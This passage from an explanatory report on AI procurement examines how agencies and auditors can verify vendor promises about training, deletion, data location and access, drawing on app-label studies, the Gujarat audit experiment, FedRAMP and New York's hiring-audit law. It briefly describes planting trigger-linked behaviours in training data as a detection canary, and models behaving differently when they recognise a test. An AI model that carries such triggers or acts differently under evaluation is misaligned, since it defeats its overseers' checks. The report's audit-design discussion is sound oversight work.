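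There seems to be no published case of an agency choosing or rejecting a model because of a test by CAISI or on USAi. Such cases may exist, because agencies don't normally publish their evaluations of competing offers. But the accessibility record gives some reason for caution, since many agencies seldom check what vendors deliver, even though GSA offers free help.

Agencies could do some of this work much more cheaply by sharing it. If 41 agencies split a $50,000 evaluation, each would pay about $1,200. They could share tests that detect a substituted model, methods for grading answers and a team that tries to extract personal data. Each agency would still need questions about its own programs and would have to run them on its own finished assistant, because the same model on USAi may have different instructions and no access to the agency's records.

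## Can a buyer verify promises about its data?

The benefits agency can learn little from an assistant's answers about what the vendor does with the conversations afterward. Vendors commonly promise not to train models on the buyer's data, to delete it on time, to store it in an agreed place, to limit who can read it, and to keep it separate from other customers' data. According to Letson and colleagues, GSA's June draft clause contained a version of each promise.

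### What phone apps say they collect

The best measurements of how accurately companies describe their own data handling come from app stores. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to list what data each app collects and why on a privacy label. Google introduced a similar form in 2022. Like accessibility reports, these labels are developers' own statements on a standard form, and Apple says it does not verify them.

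*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with what the apps did. The researchers' software ran each app for three minutes on a modified phone, pressed its buttons, recorded what data it sent over the internet and inferred why. The labels of 3,423 apps (67 percent) did not match, mostly because they left out data that the apps sent. The researchers started with about 367,000 apps and selected from those that used functions returning sensitive data or had labels that contradicted their own privacy policies. The error rate among all apps is therefore probably lower. However, three minutes of automated tapping will miss some of what an app does.

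Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, compared what almost 5,000 Android apps declared on Google's form with what the apps did, and found discrepancies in 81 percent of them. About 69 percent understated the data they collected, and 43 percent understated the data they shared. The collection figure is less reliable because it counts data that an app read on the phone, whereas Google's form covers only data that leaves the phone. The sharing figure comes from network traffic, but it still includes some transfers that Google's rules let developers omit.

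*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persists. The researchers ran 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset for up to 20 minutes each. Of the 247 that sent any data, 188 had at least one violation, though this count includes errors in privacy policies and in a technical file for Apple as well as in labels. The researchers wrote to 119 developers and received ten replies. Two agreed to improve their disclosures, and four disputed the findings. One argued that "usage data" covered a device identifier sent to an analytics company, but Apple's definitions require developers to list such identifiers separately.

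Much of the undisclosed data went to outside companies whose code the developers had built into their apps. Xiao and colleagues read 18 of these companies' guides to filling in the label and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. An AI contractor that resells another company's model could make the same mistake in good faith by passing on a statement about data without checking it.

A buyer can catch some errors without testing by comparing a vendor's statements with one another. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare Google's labels with the same developers' privacy policies, and found conflicts for 53 percent of 7,770 games and 61 percent of 1,711 other apps. The benefits agency could similarly compare its contract with the vendor's license, privacy policy and technical documentation.

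The app researchers could measure errors because they controlled the phone and could watch data leave it. An online assistant is supposed to send conversations to the vendor, and the five promises concern what happens to those conversations after they arrive.

### Did the vendor train on the data?

If a vendor broke a promise not to train its next model on an agency's conversations, the agency would see nothing unusual unless the model repeated a recognizable passage. Researchers have developed statistical tests, called membership inference, for whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most of these tests measure how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it.

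Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest methods in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. This method involves training many reference models with and without each text to measure how much difference the text makes. Even with 128 reference models, more than any benefits agency could train at the size of a commercial model, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of up to a billion parameters trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers halved the training data and trained on it twice.

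Newer results are similar. In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which covers early and late stages of training, the best test reached an AUC of 0.68. Some older studies reported about 0.8, but their comparisons were often unfair. *CheckMIABench* (2026) describes a well-known test set that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles written since the start of 2023 as non-training texts. A method could do well on it by detecting mentions of recent events. On cleaner comparisons, common methods did worse.

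However, the agency has thousands of conversations, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that combining weak signals from a whole dataset is much easier than judging a single text. If the scores follow a bell curve, a test with an AUC of 0.68 that wrongly flags 5 percent of unused texts will find only about 16 percent of the used ones. Averaging the scores of 20 independent texts raises the detection rate to about 90 percent. At an AUC of 0.55, the agency would need about 270 texts to reach the same rate.

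This works only if the agency knows how the model would have scored those texts without training on them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders cannot establish this for a commercial model, because they cannot see its training data or retrain it. They imagine an author who picked the name Harry Potter at random and kept a draft that used "Leo Osborne" instead. A model that had never seen the book would still score the Potter version as more familiar, because its training data would include Wikipedia and fan pages about him. Private conversations with a benefits agency repeat the wording of public forms and letters, so a model might also score them as familiar without having trained on them.

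### Planting a marker

The agency can avoid the comparison problem by planting text that it chose at random. It could invent 1,000 case numbers, pick one by lottery, and put only that number into conversations with the assistant. After the vendor releases a new model, the agency measures how likely the model finds each of the 1,000 numbers and ranks them. If the vendor never trained on the conversations, the model has no reason to favor the planted number, which is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The probability that it lands in the top *k* of *N* candidates is therefore at most

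*k* / *N*.

If a vendor is innocent, the marker will rank in the top 10 of 1,000 no more than 1 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider such evidence sound if the marker was chosen at random and did not influence anything else in the training data. The 1 percent limit applies to each test, so an agency that checked ten new models with fresh markers would have about a 10 percent chance of making at least one false accusation.

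The formula does not measure how often the test catches a guilty vendor. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) inserted invented sequences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. The sequences could be detected, with an AUC of 0.75, only when they were long and appeared many times. Some experiments repeated a sequence 1,000 times within one book. A vendor that removes duplicates from its training data, as many do to improve quality, might delete such a marker without looking for it.

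Markers work differently when the vendor uses conversations for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers, because this training changes a model's behavior more than its memory of particular texts. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes planting a behavior instead. The tester uploads documents that contain a rare trigger and gives good ratings to answers with an odd feature, such as a certain string of emoji, only when the trigger is present. If the vendor trains on the documents and ratings together, the new model should be slightly more likely to produce the emoji when the trigger appears.

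The three Google researchers trained 100 models on a question-answering task, half of them in a way that broke a promise not to use the documents. Their test flagged 67 percent of the models that broke the promise and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. On a second task, summarizing meetings, it caught 60 percent of the violations. With half the models in violation, a flag on the first task was correct 87 percent of the time. If only one vendor in 20 broke its promise, the same flag would be correct about 26 percent of the time, so it would justify asking the vendor more questions but hardly ending the contract.

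The planted conversations also made up 1 percent of the training data. Chen and colleagues take training set sizes of 31,000 to 144,000 conversations from published work, so 1 percent is between 310 and 1,440. A determined agency could produce that many, but if the vendor pooled ten million conversations from all its customers, 1 percent would be 100,000. The "compliant" models in the experiment were trained on the questions, answers and ratings, but not the documents. A vendor that promised not to use any of the agency's data could therefore train on the agency's conversations and still pass.

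All these tests work best when the service reports the probabilities behind its answers, and many services do not. A dishonest vendor could also reword the texts before training on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) argues that technical evidence in a copyright dispute is useful only if it still works after such rewording.

### Did the vendor delete it?

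A vendor that must delete conversations within 30 days might still have one in a backup on day 31. The agency can see that the conversation has disappeared from its own account, but not whether the vendor still has a copy. An auditor with access to the vendor's storage could find a leftover copy, though failing to find one would not prove that none existed. The deletion certificate that GSA's clause requires at the end of a contract does not solve this, because it is another statement from the vendor.

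A court can also override a deletion promise. In May 2025, a federal court in New York hearing copyright suits against OpenAI by The New York Times and other news organizations ordered the company to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to know whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that the court refused days later to reconsider or narrow the order.

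Whether the order affected a customer depended on the product. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT as covered, along with business customers using the ordinary API. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt. API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also exempt, because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

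OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. A covered user who deleted a chat on June 1 could have expected it to be gone by July 1, but OpenAI still had to keep it months later. The company did not break its terms, which make an exception for legal requirements.

OpenAI's duty to save new records ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement with the news organizations. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* quotes the judge's October 9 order, which put this into effect. OpenAI still had to keep the records it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep saving the outputs of certain accounts. On October 22, the company said it was storing limited data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. The data probably starts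 in April because chats that users deleted that month were still awaiting removal when OpenAI was first ordered to save records.

If a contractor had built the benefits agency's assistant on the ordinary API, the order would have covered the public's conversations about their benefits, even though the agency had no part in the lawsuit. An agency should ask which of the developer's products its contractor uses, and require prompt notice of any order that stops deletion. Zero retention gives better protection against a court order than a 30-day limit, but the agency cannot observe whether the developer follows either policy.

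### Where is the data, and who can reach it?

A vendor that promised to keep data in the United States breaks the promise if a backup system copies it to another country. The agency can partly check a server's location by timing its replies. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a server that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. But that server may only forward the conversation to another one, and timing cannot locate a stored copy that doesn't respond to requests. To check for these, the agency depends on the vendor's system settings and records.

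A vendor's promise to limit human access is harder to check. If an employee reads a claimant's conversation out of curiosity, the only trace the agency might see is in an access log, which the vendor writes. Cryptography can make later changes to the log detectable, but it can't restore an entry that the vendor's system never recorded. The agency can test the log by asking the vendor's support staff to look into a particular conversation and then checking whether the log shows that they opened it. A missing entry proves that the log is incomplete, but a correct one shows only that the log records support staff's access when they open conversations in the usual way.

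The agency could also plant a web address in an invented claimant's conversation and watch for visits to it. A visit would be a warning sign rather than proof of snooping, because automated security scanners also open links. An employee who reads the conversation without clicking the link would go unnoticed.

If customers' data isn't kept separate, another customer's assistant might retrieve the agency's files, or the agency might receive someone else's. The agency can test for this by opening two accounts, storing an invented claimant's record in one, and trying to retrieve it from the other. Retrieving the record even once proves a breach. If repeated attempts fail, that is some evidence that the two accounts are separate, but the result may not apply to other customers, who may be on different servers or have different settings.

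### Letting hardware prove what is running

Chips that can show which model is running can also protect the buyer's data, using a technique called confidential computing. The server's owner normally cannot read what is in the chip's protected area. Before sending a conversation, the agency's computer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of an approved program, the agency's computer encrypts the conversation so that only the protected area can open it. The random number prevents the vendor from reusing an old signed fingerprint.

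Engineers call this signed record an attestation. Unlike an attestation from the vendor, it relies on the chip's resistance to tampering rather than the vendor's honesty. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secret keys from such chips, so the method protects better against a curious employee than against a company determined to break into its own machines.

The fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If the approved version saves every conversation to an outside file, the fingerprint will still match. Someone other than the vendor has to read the source code, confirm that it produces that fingerprint, and repeat both checks after every update. The protection also ends wherever the conversation leaves the protected area unencrypted, for example on its way to a monitoring tool.

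If a program passes such a review and discards each conversation after answering, the vendor has no conversations to train on, read or delete late. The review can also check how the program keeps each customer's data separate. The chip's record does not prove where the server is, although location matters less if nobody there can read the data.

### Keeping the data in the building

The agency can avoid relying on most of these promises by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The developer then never receives the conversations. To confirm this, the agency can block the machines' outgoing connections and watch for attempts to connect.

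An agency that runs a model on its own hardware is responsible for deleting its data, deciding where the data is stored and controlling who can access it, and its staff can inspect the disks and logs. The agency also has to pay for the hardware and for people to maintain it, and it cannot use closed models. If it hires a contractor to host the model, it must again rely on promises about its data, this time from the contractor.

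### From provable to merely trusted

None of the five promises can be fully proven when the assistant runs on the vendor's ordinary servers. The table ranks them by how much evidence the agency can collect for itself, starting with the easiest to check.

| Promise | What the buyer can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from other customers | Whether one test account can reach another's records | Separation from every other customer |
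| Storage in an agreed place | Roughly where the server that replies is | The location of backups and other copies |
| No training on the data | Whether a new model favors a planted marker | Most cases in which the marker leaves no measurable effect |
| Limited human access | Whether the log records a visit that the buyer arranged | Every visit that the log omits |
| Deletion on time | Whether the data has gone from the buyer's own account | Whether any other copy remains |

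The order of the middle rows is debatable. A well-designed marker test can produce stronger evidence of a breach than a timing test, but it takes far more work and will often miss a real breach. Deletion belongs at the bottom because a hidden copy that nobody uses has no effect the agency could detect.

The agency can also rely less on these promises by sending the vendor less data. Many eligibility questions can be answered from a person's age, income and household size, so the agency's own software could remove names and claim numbers before sending the conversation. Staff can check the software by reading what it sends. Some people will still be identifiable from an unusual combination of details. An assistant that looks up individual claims also needs some identifier, but a temporary code that only the agency can link to a person would often be enough.

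## What makes an outside audit trustworthy?

An auditor who can inspect a vendor's storage and training records can check promises that the benefits agency cannot. The agency then has to trust the auditor instead of the vendor. That may not be much better, because the audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor known for finding faults may get less work.

### The Gujarat experiment

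The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements, because factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

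The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to these private audits in two regions. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
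- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

To measure the accuracy of the old system, the colleges also took readings at some of the 240 factories that still used it. Auditors there had reported 7 percent of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

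Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. More honest audits seem to have changed behavior mainly where a factory had reason to fear the result. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

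Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There is weaker evidence for two of them. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system after a college unexpectedly rechecked one of their readings there. There is no comparable evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or the common pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could accept the higher fee and still measure nothing if there were no rechecks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were not randomly assigned.

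Even a 20 percent recheck rate poses a high risk to an auditor who cheats repeatedly. If an auditor invents ten readings, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, the chance that a college rechecks at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A defense supplier with a false security score faces a far lower risk in a year.

### Cloud security assessors

The US government buys cloud services under a system closer to Gujarat's old one, because vendors hire and pay the outside assessors. FedRAMP certifies the security of cloud services, including AI tools that run in the cloud. It began in 2011 so that agencies could share one review instead of each doing its own. Defense suppliers also hire and pay their outside assessors for cybersecurity certification.

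The news organization ProPublica investigated the outside assessments of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. Microsoft hired two assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms admitted privately in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed from Microsoft, and that both recommended the product anyway. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

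FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to confidentially report problems they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in their official reports. This revealed some security problems, but the need for a private channel suggests that FedRAMP did not fully trust the official reports. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet its expectations.

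FedRAMP's own staff had spent 480 hours reviewing Microsoft's GCC High by October 2023 and still lacked diagrams showing where the company encrypted the data. FedRAMP authorized the product in December 2024 with a warning about unknown risks, largely because agencies were already using it. A skeptical second reviewer is therefore of limited use if it cannot get the records it requests or cannot realistically reject the product.

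FedRAMP has since changed its rules. *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the new ones in June, and they become mandatory on January 1, 2027. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), assessors must examine security measures at a technical level, reading the code where appropriate, instead of relying on documents and screenshots. They must also confirm that the measures work. FedRAMP (2025) had tested part of this approach in a pilot, in which 26 vendors tried to automate their security checks and had assessors validate the method.

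Assessors will examine more under the new rules, but their conclusions will be less independent of the vendor. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, when FedRAMP itself decides whether to certify a product, assessors no longer write a separate report or recommend an outcome. They give their findings to the vendor, which includes them in its own record. The assessor must check that the vendor has not altered the findings inappropriately, and FedRAMP expects the assessor to join its review and explain any concerns. An agency sponsoring a product through the older process can still request a traditional report and recommendation, and probably should.

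FedRAMP's (2026) rules for assessors require an accreditation body to inspect each firm every year. A firm must normally wait two years after advising on a product before assessing it, and a firm that loses its recognition twice cannot regain it. The rules do not seem to require anyone to repeat a random sample of an assessor's tests, as the colleges in Gujarat did. There also seems to be no published study of how often assessors are wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether GCC High was an exception.

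### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has relied more on publicity. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

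For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but claimed in a disclaimer that its software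 was not covered. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted nothing and an outsider cannot tell whether it uses no such software, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring the law.

Employers also had a reason to hide unfavorable results. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, which might cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Selective publication would explain this, but the researchers could not prove it.

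*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a later and larger collection of 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. The results were less favorable to employers, with 53 percent of the audits including at least one ratio below 0.8. The audits also had serious weaknesses. In 83 percent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, sometimes for most of them. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and some audits used scores from a random-number generator, which don't measure how the software treats people. The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a company could post an audit that included none of its own applicants.

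The city did little to catch such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review of the city's enforcement that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

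Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the potential violations concerned the auditors' independence. Their firm sells the audits the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. All 32 companies in the comparison had published audits, so it could not show anything about employers that should have posted one and did not. The city agreed to fully adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to create a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about.

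The benefits agency can avoid much of this trouble by naming in the purchasing contract the assistant that needs an audit and setting the date, so the vendor cannot decide whether the requirement applies. Gujarat's rules depended on what a factory made and how much wastewater it produced, which left less room for interpretation. Even so, about 30 percent of the factories in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, and some of them claimed to be exempt.

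### What an AI auditor needs to see

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the vendor opens to inspection.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's outputs | How often it answers the auditor's questions falsely | Why it fails, and what the vendor does with conversations |
| The model's internals | How it behaves without its filters, and possible signs that it recognizes a test | Who reads the conversations, and whether the vendor deletes them |
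| Company records and staff | Whether conversations entered the training data, and whether deletion and monitoring worked | Anything the company did not record or leaves out |

An auditor needs only the model's outputs to check the 3 percent limit on false answers. The agency could run the same check itself, though perhaps with less skill. Internal access helps when the model may behave differently during a test, because the auditor can look for signs of this in the model's calculations as well as its answers. Such methods are still immature, so finding no signs is weak evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests and real conversations.

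Checking the promise not to train on the agency's data requires access to company records, because the agency's own test with a planted case number would often miss a violation. An auditor with the training files could search them for the number. But the vendor might hand over only some of the files, so the auditor should compare their total size with the training logs and ask the engineers who assembled the files about any difference. An auditor can also find failures in the records that nobody at the company has noticed. For example, an auditor who compared the filter settings with the company's policy could have found the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which a test of the public product would have missed.

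A buyer often cannot give auditors this access itself. *Null Compliance* notes that employers typically lease their hiring software, and that neither they nor their auditors can usually see the developer's training data or how the system works internally. An agency that buys an assistant from a reseller is in the same position. Unless the reseller obtains audit rights from the developer before the agency awards the contract, the audit will cover only the assistant's outputs.

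Researchers have begun to propose standard levels of audit, so that buyers can tell a brief test from a deep investigation. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues described three ways for outsiders to review whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks: minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes audits of leading AI developers, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". These range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

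Such levels would let the benefits agency ask for a certain depth of audit without having to define it. They would also make it harder for a vendor to present a week of testing as a full audit. But a level describes only how thorough the audit was, so the agency still needs the results and its own limit on false answers.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

Good audits cost more than bad ones. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the usual price, because the usual price did not cover the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but they call these figures far from definitive. Nobody can yet estimate this for AI audits.

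Even the price of a cloud security assessment is hard to find. In January, FedRAMP (2026) proposed that vendors report what they spend on assessments, as a 2022 law requires. According to the law firm Wiley's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*, the program would not share the figures unless legally required to, so agencies would still have trouble recognizing a fee too low to pay for real testing.

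Vendors could pay for audits through a common pool, which would spread the cost and keep them from paying their own auditors directly. A fee of 0.25 percent on $40 million of AI orders would raise $100,000, enough for two $50,000 audits. Small vendors would pay in proportion to their sales. Agencies can also share the audit results, as university libraries do with accessibility evaluations.

Vendors are right that a full audit can expose trade secrets, but an auditor does not have to publish everything it sees. It can sign a confidentiality agreement, read the source code on the vendor's premises and report only whether the code deletes conversations on time. The agency should worry more about a vendor that claims secrecy to remove embarrassing findings. The auditor could send the agency the full report, mark each passage the vendor removed from the public version and give the reason for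 the removal. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report drew on examples withheld from the public, so outside readers could not check those examples themselves.

The shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle. Few people can examine a large model's internals, and many of those who can either work for AI developers or may want to. Testing outputs is easier, since it mostly takes subject knowledge, careful grading and some statistics. Better pay may also attract more auditors. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered for the new system in both years than it could use. The same may not happen with AI, because Gujarat already had certified firms and training an AI specialist takes years.

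If auditors can cover only 20 of 100 products a year, the government could choose the 20 at random. Each vendor would then have about a 67 percent chance of at least one audit during a five-year contract. For the riskiest systems, such as those that decide claims without human review, yearly audits would be safer than random selection.

### Terms a buyer can write

The Gujarat experiment tested several reforms together, so an agency that copies only one reform has little evidence that the reform will work alone. The benefits agency could write most of them into its solicitation and contract, but it would probably need GSA or another central body to run the lottery and the pool.

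The central body would draw the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. Firms that had advised the vendor on the product in the previous two years would be ineligible, and the vendor could object to a firm only for a stated conflict, such as recent work for a competitor. The pool would pay the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the work, regardless of the findings.

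The contract would list the access that the auditor needs to check each promise. Checking for false answers would require access to the deployed assistant, while checking the promises about data would require training files, deletion logs and staff interviews. If the vendor refused any of this, the auditor would record the refusal and mark that promise as unverified. An assessor who could not get a diagram would then have to say so in the report, instead of mentioning it privately.

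A university or government laboratory that does not compete for audits would repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. The vendor would have to keep the tested version available for a few weeks, since an update might change the results. Small differences would prove little because they could be due to chance. If the auditor found 30 false answers in 1,000, the laboratory could plausibly find 45 in a fresh sample of the same kind by chance alone, but 60 would be much less likely. Auditors whose results were consistently too favorable would earn less and eventually come off the list.

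The auditor would send its report to the agency and the vendor at the same time, and the vendor could attach a response but not edit the findings. All three would agree before the audit to publish a summary, so that the vendor could not decide whether to publish after seeing the results. The summary would list the version tested, where the questions came from, what access the auditor had and what failures it found. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency keep all audits in one public archive, because New York's employers often replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The archive would also let other agencies see whether an assistant had improved since its last audit.

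Finally, the contract has to set a consequence for a bad result. If the limit is 3 percent false answers and the auditor finds 6 percent, the vendor might have 30 days to get below the limit before a new test, and the buyer would pay less if it failed again. Without such a term, the vendor could have little reason to improve, like the Gujarat factories that were only slightly over the pollution limit and had little reason to clean up even though their auditors were more honest.

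## How much power does a buyer have over an AI vendor?

A vendor will accept random audits and a lower price if its system fails only if it wants the contract badly enough. If the benefits agency's terms would cost the vendor more than the sale is worth, the vendor can decline to bid, and the agency then has to soften the terms or find another supplier.

### What gives a buyer leverage

Suppose the vendor expects a profit of $600,000 on the agency's $2 million order. It will probably accept terms that cost $200,000 to meet, but it won't spend $1.5 million retraining a model for this one customer unless other customers would pay for it too.

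Most agencies are tiny customers for the largest AI developers. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, so a $2 million order would have been about 0.014 percent of it. Even its agreement with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million over two years, came to at most 0.7 percent a year. OpenAI had a defense contract with the same ceiling and annualized revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Both companies have probably grown since, which would make these shares smaller. Agencies also buy AI through cloud providers and contractors, but there seems to be no public total for those sales. The benefits agency's $2 million order would matter more to a reseller with $20 million in revenue, because it would be a tenth of the total.

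A small customer can still bargain if it has a good alternative and can switch cheaply. Suppose leaving its current assistant would cost an agency $700,000, and a recurring fault costs it $100,000 a year. With two years left on the contract, the agency would lose money by leaving over that fault, and the vendor can work this out too.

Some agencies can drop an AI vendor much more easily than others. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), GSA said it would suspend Anthropic's models on USAi immediately, while the Defense Department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. GSA could switch easily because USAi offers several companies' models, but the Defense Department had built Claude into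 its systems and its contractors' products. GSA's March draft clause would have made switching easier by requiring vendors to let agencies export their records in open formats.

The buyer also has to be able to manage without the product. An agency can wait six months for a better offer if it still has staff answering the telephones, but if it has already closed its call center, it will have to accept almost anything the vendor proposes.

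### Models for a dollar

GSA's OneGov program negotiates prices for the whole federal government at once. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to charge agencies $1 for a year of service, and Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. In September, xAI offered 18 months for 42 cents.

These prices saved agencies money but left them very little payment to withhold. The right to demand a lower price for a defective product is worth almost nothing when the product costs a dollar. On a $1 order, the cap on decommissioning costs in GSA's final clause would be 25 cents.

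A company that sells for a dollar presumably wants something else, such as federal employees who are used to its product by the time the price goes up. This gives agencies some power early on, while they can still refuse the product, but that power shrinks as they connect the model to their records and train their staff on it. The benefits agency should therefore settle the renewal price and the testing terms before it starts using the model, even if the first year is nearly free. It could also spend some of the savings on a $50,000 evaluation.

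Cheap offers from several companies help agencies avoid depending on one vendor. An agency that tests three models on its own questions every few months knows which one it would switch to. But a small company can't sell for 42 cents for long, so these prices may leave agencies with fewer vendors later.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) allowed some uses that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack targets by itself.

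In fall 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called the company's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

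Amodei publicly refused on February 26. On February 27, Trump issued his order to all agencies, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day, the department's lead negotiator emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

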